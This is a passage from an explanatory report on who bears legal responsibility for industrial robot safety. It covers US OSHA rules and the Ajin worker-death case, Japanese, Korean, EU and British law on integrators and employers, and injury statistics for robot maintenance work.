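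The machine-guarding rule, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires employers to protect operators and anyone else in the machine area from hazards such as moving parts and flying sparks. Employers can choose the method, so a fence, an interlocked gate or a light curtain can each comply if it keeps people out of danger. An inspector could have objected to the gaps in the Michigan die-casting company's rail under this rule without mentioning robots.

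The lockout/tagout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, covers repairs, cleaning and other servicing during which a machine could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. The employer must write a procedure, supply locks, train workers and check at least once a year that people follow the procedure. A worker shuts the machine down, disconnects it from every energy source, locks each disconnect, releases any stored energy and then verifies that the machine is de-energized. Push buttons and selector switches do not count as disconnects because they only interrupt the control circuit. Opening an interlocked gate therefore stops a robot but does not lock it out, and a colleague could close the gate and restart the cell.

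Employers don't have to require lockout for minor servicing during normal production if the work is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and other measures protect the worker effectively. This exception does not cover a worker who steps into a live cell with nothing reliable to keep the robot still, even if the task looks like minor servicing. Clearing a fault can look that way because it may happen many times in a shift and can take less time than a full lockout.

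When no specific rule covers a hazard, OSHA can use the General Duty Clause. It must then show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and that a feasible measure would have removed or substantially reduced it. A requirement in a consensus standard, such as one against trapping people between a robot arm and a post, is evidence that the hazard was recognised and that a remedy was feasible, but the employer can still argue that the remedy would not work in its own plant.

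In its guide for inspectors, dated September 2021 on its *Robotics Hazard Recognition* page, OSHA tells them to obtain the risk assessment before evaluating a robot system. They then check whether the employer has extended it to new tasks, whether anyone has disabled a safeguard, and whether the maintenance plan identifies the critical components. OSHA has no rule specific to robots, so an employer without a risk assessment has not broken one, but it will struggle to show that it looked for the hazard.

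### When OSHA can cite the integrator

Inspectors can cite more than one company for the same hazard under OSHA's *Multi-Employer Citation Policy* (1999). They first decide what role each company played, then whether it did enough. The policy's examples mostly concern guardrails, chemicals and wiring, but the roles are easy to apply to a robot cell.

| Role | Robot example | When OSHA can cite the company |
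|---|---|---|
| Creating employer: caused a hazard that violates an OSHA rule | An integrator leaves a gap in the fence | Even if only another company's workers are exposed |
| Exposing employer: its own workers face the hazard | The factory, or a staffing agency that sent workers there | If it knew or should have known of the hazard and did not do what it could to protect them |
| Correcting employer: has the job of fixing the hazard | A contractor that maintains gates and light curtains | If it did not take reasonable care to find and fix faults |
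| Controlling employer: has general authority over the site | A car company supervising several contractors on a new line | If it did not take reasonable care to prevent and detect violations |

In one of OSHA's examples, an electrical subcontractor fails to ground an outlet. OSHA would not cite the general contractor, because it cannot see the fault, knows that the subcontractor is competent, and has asked whether the equipment is safe. An employer might not get the same leniency when a reputable integrator enters the wrong speed limit in a robot's controller. The general contractor in the example is a controlling employer, and OSHA expects more of a company when its own employees are in danger.

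A company that cannot fix a hazard must ask whoever is in charge to correct it, tell its workers about it and find another reasonable way to protect them. If the danger is extreme, the company must take them off the job.

OSHA's power over integrators is limited, though. Under the General Duty Clause, it can cite only employers whose own staff are exposed to the hazard. It therefore cannot use the clause against an integrator that exposes only other companies' workers to a hazard covered by ISO 10218 but by no OSHA rule. The policy covers companies that share a worksite, so it probably excludes a maker that only shipped the arm. An integrator that has finished and left is also hard to cite, because the Act gives OSHA only six months from a violation to issue a citation. States with their own safety programmes did not have to adopt the policy.

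The policy has lasted more than two decades despite numerous court challenges, according to Safety+Health's *Workplace exposure*. But by the time a robot cell injures someone, OSHA often can't act against the companies that helped design it.

### The death of Regina Elsea

On 18 June 2016 an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a company in Cusseta, Alabama, that stamped metal parts for Hyundai and Kia. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, entered a robot cell with three co-workers to clear a sensor fault. A robot restarted and pinned her against another machine. She died the next day, according to Business Insurance's *Auto parts maker must pay more than $1M in worker's death* (2023).

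Nobody in the cell had locked out the machinery. Ajin had a lockout procedure but knew that supervisors had not enforced it effectively for at least two years, according to the Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered cells without locking out at least five times in front of their supervisors, who did not intervene. In two other instances, the supervisors themselves entered without locking out. OSHA also cited Ajin for failing to provide locks. Elsea was following the practice of the people around her, unlike the Michigan operator in 1984, who had ignored a warning from his colleagues.

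Elsea was a temporary worker hired through the staffing agency Alliance Total Solutions. Alliance and a second agency, Joynus Staffing, supplied about 250 workers to the plant, according to the Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016). OSHA cited each agency for two serious violations concerning lockout procedures and making sure workers had locks. The agencies neither designed nor ran the cell, but they could have asked whether the workers they sent had locks and knew how to use them.

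David Michaels, then head of OSHA, also criticised Hyundai and Kia. He said their production targets often made suppliers' employees work six or seven days a week, and in 2015 he had warned the carmakers' top managers about conditions at their suppliers. OSHA cited neither carmaker. The multi-employer policy doesn't easily cover them, because a customer can pressure a plant without having any authority over its safety.

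OSHA proposed penalties of $2,565,621 for the three companies in December 2016. Good Jobs First's *Violation Tracker Individual Record* lists Ajin's share as $2,515,737. The other $49,884 works out at $12,471 for each of the two agencies' four violations, which was then the legal maximum for a serious violation. Ajin's total was much larger because OSHA classed 19 violations as wilful and penalised each instance separately. At the maximum of $124,709 each, those 19 would come to about $2.37 million.

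The Justice Department prosecuted Ajin separately, and the company pleaded guilty to wilfully violating the lockout rule. In November 2020 a federal court fined it $500,000, the statutory maximum, and ordered it to pay $1 million in restitution to Elsea's estate. The court also put the company on probation for three years, with an outside auditor overseeing a safety plan that included weekly lockout inspections and anonymous reporting of concerns.

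The charge was a misdemeanour, Insurance Journal (2020) reported. That is the most serious federal charge for a wilful safety violation that kills a worker, according to Plant Services' *Fabcon Precast pleads guilty to willfully violating OSHA safety rule*, a report on another company's case. The offence requires a breach of a specific rule, so violating the General Duty Clause is not enough. The lack of a robot rule can therefore matter more in a criminal case than in a civil one, although the lockout rule clearly applied at Ajin.

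### A penalty still undecided after ten years

Ajin contested the civil penalties before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body that hears challenges to OSHA citations. On 10 February 2023, an administrative law judge upheld most of the violations. OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023) put the penalties at more than $1.3 million, while Business Insurance reported $1,072,498.

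Neither sum is final. OSHRC's list of pending cases shows that the Commission took up the ruling for review on 23 March 2023. In its *Briefing Notice*, the Commission asked whether the judge should have used the criminal plea agreement as evidence of wilfulness, and whether the judge was wrong to downgrade five violations from wilful to serious. It also asked about Ajin's claim that OSHA had targeted the company out of bias against Korean employers. The size of the penalty is also open to review.

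The Commission then fell below the two members it needs to decide cases. It reviewed no cases in fiscal year 2024 and had no members by the time Investigate Midwest published *Federal worker safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025). A new chairman took office that autumn, but the Commission still lacked a second member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Morgan Lewis Partner Sworn in as Safety Review Board Chair* (2025).

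OSHRC's *Commissioners' Monthly Docket Report at Close of Business on June 30, 2026* (2026) still listed Ajin's case, ten years after Elsea's death. The Commission closed no cases in July, and it appears not to have decided Ajin's case by early November.

Milton Jones, president of a union that represents food workers, told Investigate Midwest that the empty Commission let employers delay both safety improvements and fines. The Act does generally suspend the deadline for correcting a violation while an employer contests it in good faith. In Ajin's case, the criminal court's probation order partly offset the delay by requiring lockout reforms long before the civil dispute ended.

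### Fines compared with civil awards

From January 2025, the maximum OSHA penalty was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful one. The $10 million verdict against Litton in 1983 was about 60 times the maximum for a wilful violation, even before adjusting for inflation. After Wanda Holbrook's death, regulators proposed a fine of $7,000.

The advantage of a fine over a civil award is that it can be imposed before anyone gets hurt. OSHA can cite an employer because workers enter a live cell, whether or not the robot moves. But a small fine is a weak incentive when breaking the rule saves money every day. OSHA said that Ajin had taken shortcuts "to minimize downtime and maintain production".

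Suppose a lockout stops a line for ten minutes, each minute costs $100, and faults occur twice a day on 250 days a year. Skipping lockout then saves 10 × $100 × 2 × 250 = $500,000 a year. If the chance of a wilful citation is 5 per cent a year, the expected fine is 0.05 × $165,514, or about $8,300. Even 19 wilful penalties at once would raise the expected fine only to about $157,000. This calculation uses invented figures and leaves out the cost of an injury, higher insurance premiums and a possible prosecution. A better remedy may be a cell where workers can clear sensor faults from outside the fence.

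Large civil awards mostly put pressure on makers and integrators. They are rare and come years later, and insurance may cover them, but a single award can exceed the price of a robot cell. The restitution in the Ajin case was unusual because the employer had to pay $1 million to the worker's estate. Workers' compensation exclusivity would normally have kept the estate from winning that money by suing the employer.

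### Japan's fence rule

Japan's 1983 robot rules, which followed Kenji Urada's death, are part of its Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health. Article 150-4 requires employers to install a fence or enclosure, or take a similar measure, wherever a running robot could endanger workers.

Other articles cover work inside the fence. Before anyone programs a robot while standing within its reach, the employer must set rules on procedure, arm speed, signals between workers and what to do if something goes wrong. The programmer or a colleague keeping watch must be able to stop the robot immediately, and a sign on the start switch must warn others not to use it. The employer must also have someone check the cables, arm movement, brakes and emergency stop before programming begins. For inspection and repair, the employer must stop the robot and lock or label the start switch, unless the job requires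 the robot to run.

Workers need ten hours of special training for programming and thirteen for inspection and repair, and both totals include practical work. Breaking the ordinance's safety requirements is punishable by up to six months' imprisonment or a fine of up to 500,000 yen.

The robot provisions exempt machines whose drive motors are all rated at 80 watts or less. This rule for employers also influenced robot design, because it gave makers a reason to keep small arms under the limit. But motor power is a crude measure of danger, since even a weak arm can carry a sharp tool.

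In December 2013 the labour ministry relaxed its interpretation of the fence rule without changing the text. A more powerful robot can now share a workspace with people if the employer's risk assessment shows that contact will not endanger them. The employer can also leave out the fence if it has a documented declaration that the robot and its installation comply with ISO 10218. This option gives a voluntary standard legal weight and makes the employer depend on its suppliers' documents. Japanese law places a much weaker duty on machine designers and makers, who must only endeavour to prevent accidents.

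### South Korea and the liability of managers

In November 2023, a robot killed a man at a vegetable-packing plant in South Gyeongsang province, South Korea. He worked for the robotics company and was checking a sensor before a test run. The robot, which lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets, gripped him and pushed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest. Korean press reports suggested that it had failed to distinguish him from a box. Police said they would investigate the site's safety managers for possible negligence.

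The dead man worked for the supplier and the plant belonged to the customer, so both companies could have had duties to him under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, which took effect on 27 January 2022. The Act requires top managers to provide the staff, budget and systems needed for safety. This duty can extend to a contractor's workers if the company effectively controls the place or equipment involved. A manager whose breach leads to a death faces at least one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (very roughly $700,000), and the company faces a fine of up to 5 billion won.

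At the time of the accident, however, the Act generally did not apply to businesses with fewer than 50 employees. It began to cover those with five to 49 on 27 January 2024. Liability under the Act would therefore have depended on the company's size as well as on what its managers had failed to do. It is not clear whether prosecutors charged anyone.

Courts have imprisoned managers under the Act in cases without robots. In December 2023 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a one-year sentence for the chief executive of Hankuk Steel, after a heavy plate crushed a subcontractor's worker. An executive cannot insure against a prison term or pass it to an integrator through an indemnity clause, so the threat of prison may work where a modest fine does not. It could also encourage companies to produce paperwork that protects managers more than workers. Ajin had a written lockout procedure. A prosecutor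 applying the Korean law to similar facts would have to ask what top managers had done to make supervisors follow it.

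## When does European law treat an integrator or employer as the manufacturer?

In the European Union, whoever turns a robot arm into a working cell normally becomes the legal manufacturer of the whole cell. That is usually the integrator, but it can be an employer that builds its own cell or makes a large enough change to an existing one. The manufacturer must show that the cell is safe before anyone starts production with it, a step that has no equivalent in American workplace regulation.

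The Machinery Directive of 2006 still applies, through the national laws that implement it. On 20 January 2027 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace it and apply directly in every member state. Both are product laws that determine who must make a machine safe and prove that it is safe, but not who compensates an injured worker.

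### From declaration of incorporation to CE mark

The Regulation defines machinery as a powered assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, "joined together for a specific application". Partly completed machinery cannot perform a specific application by itself and is meant only to become part of another machine. The definition of partly completed machinery does not mention robots, but a bare robot arm fits it because the arm cannot weld or pack anything until someone attaches a tool.

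The maker must still assess the arm's risks and meet the safety requirements relevant at that stage. Other requirements can only be met later because, for example, nobody can check whether a fence is far enough from the arm until someone has decided where the arm will stand.

| | Robot arm | Finished cell |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Partly completed machinery | Machinery |
| Who signs the declaration | Maker | Integrator, or an employer that built the cell itself |
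| Declaration | Declaration of incorporation | EU declaration of conformity |
| Instructions | Assembly instructions for the integrator | Instructions for use for the employer and its workers |
| CE mark under the machinery rules | No | Yes |
| How long the signer keeps the technical file | At least 10 years | At least 10 years |

Under the current directive, the declaration of incorporation that comes with the arm must also state that nobody may put the arm into service until someone has declared the finished machine compliant.

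The integrator assesses the risks of the whole cell, compiles the technical file, writes the instructions, signs the declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which indicates that the machine meets EU requirements. Signing makes the integrator responsible for the cell's compliance, while the maker remains responsible for the arm's compliance.

Several complete machines can also form a new one if someone arranges and controls them so that they "function as an integral whole". A conveyor, a press and a robot cell may each have a CE mark, but whoever links them into a single line must assess how they affect one another and declare the line compliant. The line that killed Wanda Holbrook in Michigan was dangerous in this way, because a robot in one zone kept running while she was freeing a robot from the next zone. European law would probably have treated the integrator, Prodomax, as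 the manufacturer of the entire line, with a clear duty to assess that interaction.

The manufacturer should carry out the assessment because it knows the design and production process in detail, according to one of the recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose). This resembles Calabresi's argument for holding the cheapest cost avoider liable, although the EU legislators based their reasoning on knowledge rather than cost.

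European Union law treats an employer that builds a cell for its own factory as the manufacturer, even if it doesn't sell the cell, and the cell must comply before its first use. The Michigan die-casting company that put a used robot into an old line in the early 1980s would have had the same duties if it was its own integrator and today's rules had applied.

The Regulation covers second-hand robots imported from outside the EU as well as new ones. An importer or dealer becomes the manufacturer if it sells a machine under its own name or modifies it in a way that might affect compliance. The threshold for modification is lower than for employers, who become manufacturers only after a "substantial" modification.

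### The employer's other duties

An employer has duties to its workers whether or not it is also the manufacturer. Most of the duties that concern machines come from a separate law, Directive 2009/104/EC on work equipment, which sets minimum requirements for national rules.

Under this directive, employers must choose equipment that suits the job and the workplace, and maintain it so that it stays compliant throughout its working life. If the equipment's safety depends on its installation, a competent person must inspect it before first use and again after it is moved to a new site. The employer must also arrange a special inspection after events that could make the equipment dangerous, such as a modification or an accident, and keep the results. Workers must receive information and training.

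A CE mark doesn't end the employer's responsibility. An employer that buys a compliant cell and lets workers tape over a gate switch has broken the workplace rules, even if the integrator's declaration was accurate at delivery. The Machinery Regulation lets member states set requirements to protect workers during installation and use, as long as these don't lead to changes in the machine that conflict with the Regulation.

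### The death at Baunatal

A robot fatally injured a young contractor at Volkswagen's plant in Baunatal, Germany, at the end of June 2015. He worked for an outside company and was setting up the robot when it gripped him and pressed him against a metal plate (Johnson, 2015, *Robot Crushes Contractor to Death at VW Motor Plant in Germany*).

Controls, Drives & Automation's *Robot kills worker at VW plant* (2015) reported that a Volkswagen spokesman blamed human error rather than a technical fault. The contractor was reportedly inside the safety cage, while a second man outside it was unhurt. Volkswagen had an interest in that explanation and gave it within days of the accident. The explanation also does not address why the robot could move with a man inside the cage.

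Prosecutors opened an inquiry to rule out criminal responsibility, which Gant News' *Car assembly line robot kills worker in Germany* (2015) described as a routine step after an unnatural death. The inquiry's result does not appear to be public, and the reports do not identify the cell's legal manufacturer.

The accident does show a limit of the European system, which is that people may work on a robot cell before it has a declared manufacturer. A manufacturer must declare a machine compliant before selling it or putting it into service, which means using it for its intended purpose for the first time. If the Baunatal robot was still being set up for production, the declaration may not have been due yet. The contractor's protection would then have depended mainly on his own employer and on Volkswagen as the host. EU law requires employers that share a workplace to coordinate their safety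 measures.

### When a change makes the employer the manufacturer

The 2006 directive does not define a substantial modification. Companies and national bodies had to judge for themselves what counted, according to Murphy (2026), in *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, an article for the Law Society of Ireland that considers the new definition clearer. Under the Regulation, a change to a machine is substantial only if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

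1. Did someone change the machine, physically or digitally, after its sale or first use?
2. Was the change one that the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned?
3. Does the change affect safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk?
4. Does that hazard or risk require new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough?

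In the earlier example, a technician replaced a 4-kilogram gripper with a 9-kilogram one. The arm then needed longer to stop, which left the light curtain 320 millimetres too close. The technician made this change after the cell's first use, so the answer to the first question is yes.

The second answer depends on the integrator's handbook. If it allows payloads of up to 20 kilograms, as long as someone remeasures the stopping time and moves the light curtain, the integrator had planned for the change and the test ends there. If the handbook limits the payload to 12 kilograms, the employer has made a change the integrator had not planned for.

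The risk has clearly increased, because an operator could now reach the arm while it is moving. But the employer can fix this by moving the existing light curtain back, which adds no new protective device and doesn't change how the curtain stops the robot. The modification is therefore probably not substantial, even though an operator could lose a hand because of it. The employer does not become the manufacturer, but it still has to inspect the cell and make it safe under the work-equipment rules.

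Now suppose the employer cuts a second opening in the fence so that a forklift can collect pallets from the other side. People can walk in there too, so the opening needs its own light curtain. An engineer must connect the curtain to the safety controller and reprogram the controller to stop the arm when someone breaks either set of beams. If the integrator did not plan for a second opening, the answer to all four questions is yes.

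The employer is now the manufacturer, so it has to assess the modified cell, prepare the technical file and instructions, and sign a new declaration "on its sole responsibility". It can limit this work to the machines whose safety the change affects. For example, it doesn't have to repeat the tests on a separate packing machine further down the line if that machine is unaffected.

The table applies the same test to other changes, assuming that the manufacturer foresaw none of them.

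| Change | What the new risk requires | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a worn brake with an identical one | Nothing new | No, this is a repair |
| Moving a walkway closer to the cell | A fixed fence panel with no connection to the controls | Probably not |
| Raising the arm on a taller base | Stronger anchoring so that the robot cannot tip over | Yes |
| Raising the arm's speed through new software | A floor scanner connected to a modified safety controller | Yes |

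An employer should not be able to avoid the manufacturer's duties by choosing a weaker remedy, because the fourth question concerns what the risk requires rather than what the employer chose to install. If the employer only put a warning sign at the second opening, the cell would be unsafe and would still count as substantially modified.

### Software and safety functions that learn

The Regulation gives software a larger role than the old directive did. A machine that lacks only the software for its intended application still counts as machinery, so a supplier of a complete welding cell cannot call the cell partly completed machinery just because the customer will load the program later.

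If a company separately sells software that performs a safety function, the software can be a "safety component" and the company its manufacturer, with a separate declaration and CE mark for the software. European product regulation can therefore cover safety software before anyone installs it in a machine, whereas the judge in *Holbrook* treated the control program as part of the assembly line. That coverage does not settle who would be liable for an accident.

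The Regulation also adds requirements that would help to trace changes after delivery. A machine must be able to show which safety-critical software is installed and must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. This is more reliable than a checksum that someone has to remember to compare. Control systems must also keep a record of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years. But the record is only for demonstrating compliance to national authorities, so the Regulation gives an injured worker no right to see it.

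If a machine has what the Regulation calls "self-evolving behaviour", meaning that it changes how it acts by learning, the manufacturer must consider at the start how that behaviour is intended to develop. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and someone must be able to correct the machine at all times. Neither operators nor the machine may change safety settings in a way that could create a danger, even during learning. If software performs a safety function, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year.

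### When someone outside must check

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. Industrial robot cells are not on the Regulation's list of higher-risk machines, so an integrator can normally put a CE mark on an ordinary welding cell without having an outside body assess it.

The list has two parts. For products in Part A, a notified body, an independent organisation approved for the task by a member state, must always be involved. Part A includes safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly self-evolving behaviour. It also includes machines with such a system built in, but only the system needs outside assessment. If a supplier has had a learning safety component assessed and sold it separately, installing it does not by itself require the integrator to get a second assessment.

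Part B includes light curtains and the logic units that run safety functions. Manufacturers can assess these products themselves only if they follow harmonised standards (European standards that give a presumption of conformity) that cover every relevant requirement. If those standards are late, manufacturers have to pay for an outside assessment. At the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), participants worried that existing standards only partly covered the new cybersecurity and AI requirements. Industry groups had asked for a delay to the cybersecurity requirements, but the Commission said in April that it did not expect one.

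It is unclear which AI systems belong in Part A. Suppose a company trains a camera system to recognise people, then freezes the software before sale so that it doesn't learn in the factory. A recital exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" that only carries out programmed functions. The camera system no longer evolves, but its behaviour came from training rather than from a programmer's rules. It probably stays out of Part A, because the listed category concerns behaviour that evolves, but a manufacturer would want official guidance before relying on this reading.

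In July 2026 the European Union amended the Regulation to avoid overlap with the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French occupational risk organisation, explains that a manufacturer should not need a separate assessment under each law, but that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. The amendment did not change the definition of substantial modification or the January 2027 start date.

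EU negotiators also agreed on a package that would make more declarations and instructions digital, according to The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms*. The package does not appear to change who has to do the paperwork.

### Britain's single statute

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 puts the duties of suppliers and employers in one law. Section 2 requires employers to protect their own workers, which includes providing and maintaining safe machinery. Section 3 extends their duties to other people their business puts at risk, such as a contractor's staff.

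Section 6 of the Act covers anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies equipment for use at work. They must make it safe for the people who set, use, clean or maintain it, and provide the necessary information, including updates if a serious risk is discovered later. Installers must also ensure that nothing about the installation makes the equipment unsafe. That duty closely fits an integrator, although the Act is decades older than the ISO standard that gave integrators their central role.

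Nearly all of these duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable", so a company can weigh the risk against the cost and difficulty of reducing it. If prosecuted, the company has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Courts can impose unlimited fines and imprison individuals for up to two years. The Act mainly concerns prevention and punishment, since breaking these general duties does not by itself give an injured worker a right to sue.

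The British regulator can prosecute an integrator for a badly placed fence even if only the customer's employees were in danger. OSHA cannot do this under its General Duty Clause. Whether a change was substantial also matters less under the British Act, because a company that designs and installs a second opening has duties under the Act either way.

One clause relieves a supplier of its duty, to whatever extent is reasonable, if the customer promises in writing to take specified steps to make the equipment safe. A robot maker could use such a promise from an integrator much like a declaration of incorporation, although the extent of the relief varies with the circumstances.

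The Act has not replaced product rules. Great Britain has kept its own regulations based on the 2006 Machinery Directive, which require a declaration and marking for finished machines. The new EU Regulation will apply in Northern Ireland from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. A company that sells the same cell in Belfast and Birmingham will therefore have to follow two sets of machinery rules.

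### Is it better to have one named manufacturer?

For a new cell, the European approach has the advantage that an inspector can find the manufacturer's name and contact details on the machine and ask that company for the risk assessment of the whole installation. The integrator can't excuse itself by saying that it only connected other companies' products. Even after delivery, a manufacturer that has reason to believe the cell does not comply must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must also inform the authorities if the cell is dangerous.

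This works less well for an old cell that an employer keeps changing. The buyer of a new cell expects a declaration and can refuse final payment until it arrives, but there is no similar check when a maintenance team adds a light curtain to an old one. The employer becomes the manufacturer by making the change, without signing anything or receiving a notice. Nelson Shea observes that many companies integrate equipment without realising that ISO's requirements apply to them, which suggests that many will also not realise they have become manufacturers.

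An employer that does notice may not have the documents it needs. The original manufacturer must keep the technical file available for the authorities, but the Regulation does not entitle the customer to a copy. The employer might have to explain a safety control system that another company designed ten years earlier. A sensible purchase contract would give the employer access to the relevant parts of the file.

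The rule that limits the new manufacturer's work to the affected machines saves money but weakens the system's main advantage. After a few modifications, a production line may have one manufacturer for the original conveyor, another for the robot cell, and the employer as manufacturer of whatever it changed. An inspector then needs a good record of the changes to know whom to ask.

Disputes over the word "substantial" are also likely. Suppose the integrator left a spare connection on the safety controller, and the employer plugs a second light curtain into it and changes one setting. The employer could argue that the integrator planned for the addition, or that using a spare connection does not modify the safety control system. An authority could reply that leaving a spare connection does not amount to planning for a particular opening, and that the controller now has to stop the robot in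 a situation where it previously did not. The authority has the better argument unless the handbook describes the addition, but the definition does not mention spare connections or settings.

The Commission's planned guide to the Regulation may help clarify what counts as a substantial modification, but it will not be binding, so a court could read the definition differently. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, an April 2026 meeting summary from the European construction equipment association, listed substantial modification among the topics on which drafting was advancing. By 5 November the expert group had approved four chapters, none of them on that topic, according to IBF Solutions' *News on the future guide for the Machinery Regulation*. In October, the separate editorial group that drafts the guide had not yet fully approved its text on AI-supported safety functions.

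A larger weakness is that the system relies heavily on companies checking themselves. About 98 per cent of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to the Regulation's recitals, and many integrators are probably among them. The European Commission has acknowledged that the authorities that check products on the market lack resources. A small integrator can sign a declaration after a poor risk assessment, and no outsider may read that assessment until an accident is investigated.

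Employers can reduce their uncertainty with little effort by adding the four questions to the form engineers complete before changing a cell. They should keep the answers even when the change is not substantial. In the gripper example, the answers would not have shown the employer to be a manufacturer, but the third question would have prompted someone to measure the stopping time again.

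## Where do injury records show the division failing?

Records from several countries show that workers often get hurt around robots while clearing faults, cleaning, repairing or adjusting equipment. Safety during these tasks depends on both the integrator's safeguards and the employer's procedures, so a gap between them is especially dangerous. In the United States, deaths stayed roughly level while the number of robots grew, but no study isolates the effect of the standards.

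### Deaths in the United States

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, NIOSH researcher Layne (2023) searched the descriptions of deaths in the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. The census is a national database compiled from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, government investigations and news stories.

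He found 41 deaths in 26 years, 32 of them in manufacturing. In 2024 alone, 355 people died at work in American manufacturing, according to Manufacturing Dive. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the 41 deaths (83%). In 32 cases (78%), a robot moving under its own power made contact with the worker. This can happen without a malfunction, as it did when a robot following its program killed Wanda Holbrook.

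At least 24 of the deaths (58.5%) happened during maintenance of the robot. Seventeen descriptions specified the type of maintenance, and in 12 of them the worker was unjamming the robot, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

The share of descriptions that mentioned maintenance rose from 42.1% (8 of 19) in 1992–2004 to 72.7% (16 of 22) in 2005–2017. Layne warns that this may only reflect fuller descriptions, since the database gave investigators much more space from 2011. In Layne's data, the number of descriptions that named the type of robot also doubled, from 10 to 20, so fuller descriptions could explain the entire increase. If so, maintenance was probably just as common in the earlier deaths, and the overall figure of 58.5% is too low.

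The total of 41 is probably also too low, because the database had no separate code for robots and a keyword search misses descriptions that don't use the right words. An earlier NIOSH count, cited by Orr & Reno, found 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. The criteria for a robot-related death probably differed between the two counts.

### Injuries that workers survived

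The early surveys were small. Sanderson and colleagues cite a Swedish series of 36 injuries, 14 of them during normal operation and 15 during repair, programming or set-up. In a Swedish survey cited by CDC, programming and repair accounted for the largest share of injuries and unauthorised entry for only 5.1%. Programming and repair were also the largest category in a Japanese survey, but it appears to cover the 18 near-accidents that Kawaguchi and colleagues analysed, so it is weak evidence about injuries.

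*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analysed a much larger set of 369 injuries reported in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 46% occurred during operation, 43% during maintenance, and 11% during installation and preparation. According to the paper, the operation accidents involved abnormal tasks, such as removing debris without properly stopping the robot, so the 46% figure does not show that normal production is as dangerous as maintenance. Another country's statistics might count debris removal as maintenance.

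American employers covered by federal OSHA must report any work-related amputation, hospital admission or eye loss within 24 hours. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and the most common injuries were finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The researchers call for guards and sensors that can detect individual extremities, because a safeguard that detects a person walking in may miss a hand. Their data leave out most injuries in Michigan, which runs its own safety programme and, in Layne's count, tied with Ohio for the most deaths, with six each.

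The largest set of claims comes from Ohio's state insurance fund. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims that together cost $8.3 million. Most were minor, and 85% involved seven days or fewer off work. Claims from six workers with permanent total disabilities accounted for about half of the cost.

Many of the Ohio injuries had little to do with a moving robot. Strains and similar injuries made up 20.6% of claims, and falls, slips and trips made up 10.6%. At least 202 claims involved a robot without power. A light curtain doesn't protect a technician who hurts her back lifting a gripper or falls from a platform while servicing the arm. Falls cost an average of $21,498 per claim, compared with $7,718 for all claims.

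Temporary staffing agencies employed the injured worker in 98 of the claims from manufacturing workplaces. Regina Elsea, who died at Ajin, was also an agency worker. The division among maker, integrator and employer leaves open whether the agency or the host company should train such a worker on a particular cell. According to Suresh and colleagues, OSHA and NIOSH recommend that the two share responsibility and define it in their contract.

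### Why fault-clearing falls between the parties

A fence works well during normal production because nobody needs to be behind it. When a part jams, someone has to go in, and their protection then depends largely on lockout and on how the integrator arranged the controls.

An instruction to lock out before entering is not enough, though, because some maintenance needs the power on. In A3's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, an industry expert named Taubitz estimates that this is true at some point in about 95 per cent of maintenance tasks after a breakdown. This is a practitioner's estimate, not a measurement. If the integrator has not provided a safe way to work with the power on, the employer has to rely on technicians' judgement about when to cut it.

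A safeguard can work as designed and still not fully protect workers. ISHN's *Friskier robots can be riskier robots* describes an OSHA case at a car-parts plant where robots stood in cages with interlocked gates. Opening a gate switched off the robots and the rotating tables but did not lock out their energy, and an employee got hurt.

In another accident, from OSHA's guide for inspectors, a robot struck a worker who was programming it and did not expect it to move. The robot was working as the integrator had set it up. OSHA gives these possible causes: the worker did not know the program, the cell had no designated places to program from with a clear view, and the teach pendant had no enabling device, the switch that stops the arm when released. The employer is responsible for training and the integrator for the layout. The maker should supply a suitable pendant, but an employer with an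 old robot may have to replace the pendant.

The table applies the same division to the tasks that recur in the injury records.

| Task | What the maker could do | What the integrator could do | What the employer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeing a jammed part | Provide a way to move the arm without drive power | Let workers reach common jams from outside the fence, and stop every machine that could hit someone inside | Enforce lockout, and have the cell redesigned if jams keep happening |
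| Cleaning a sensor | Provide a reliable start interlock | Mount the sensor out of the robot's reach, and require a manual reset before restart | Forbid cleaning in automatic mode |
| Programming or adjusting the robot | Supply an enabling device and a reduced-speed mode | Provide places to stand with a clear view and room to escape | Train programmers on the existing program |
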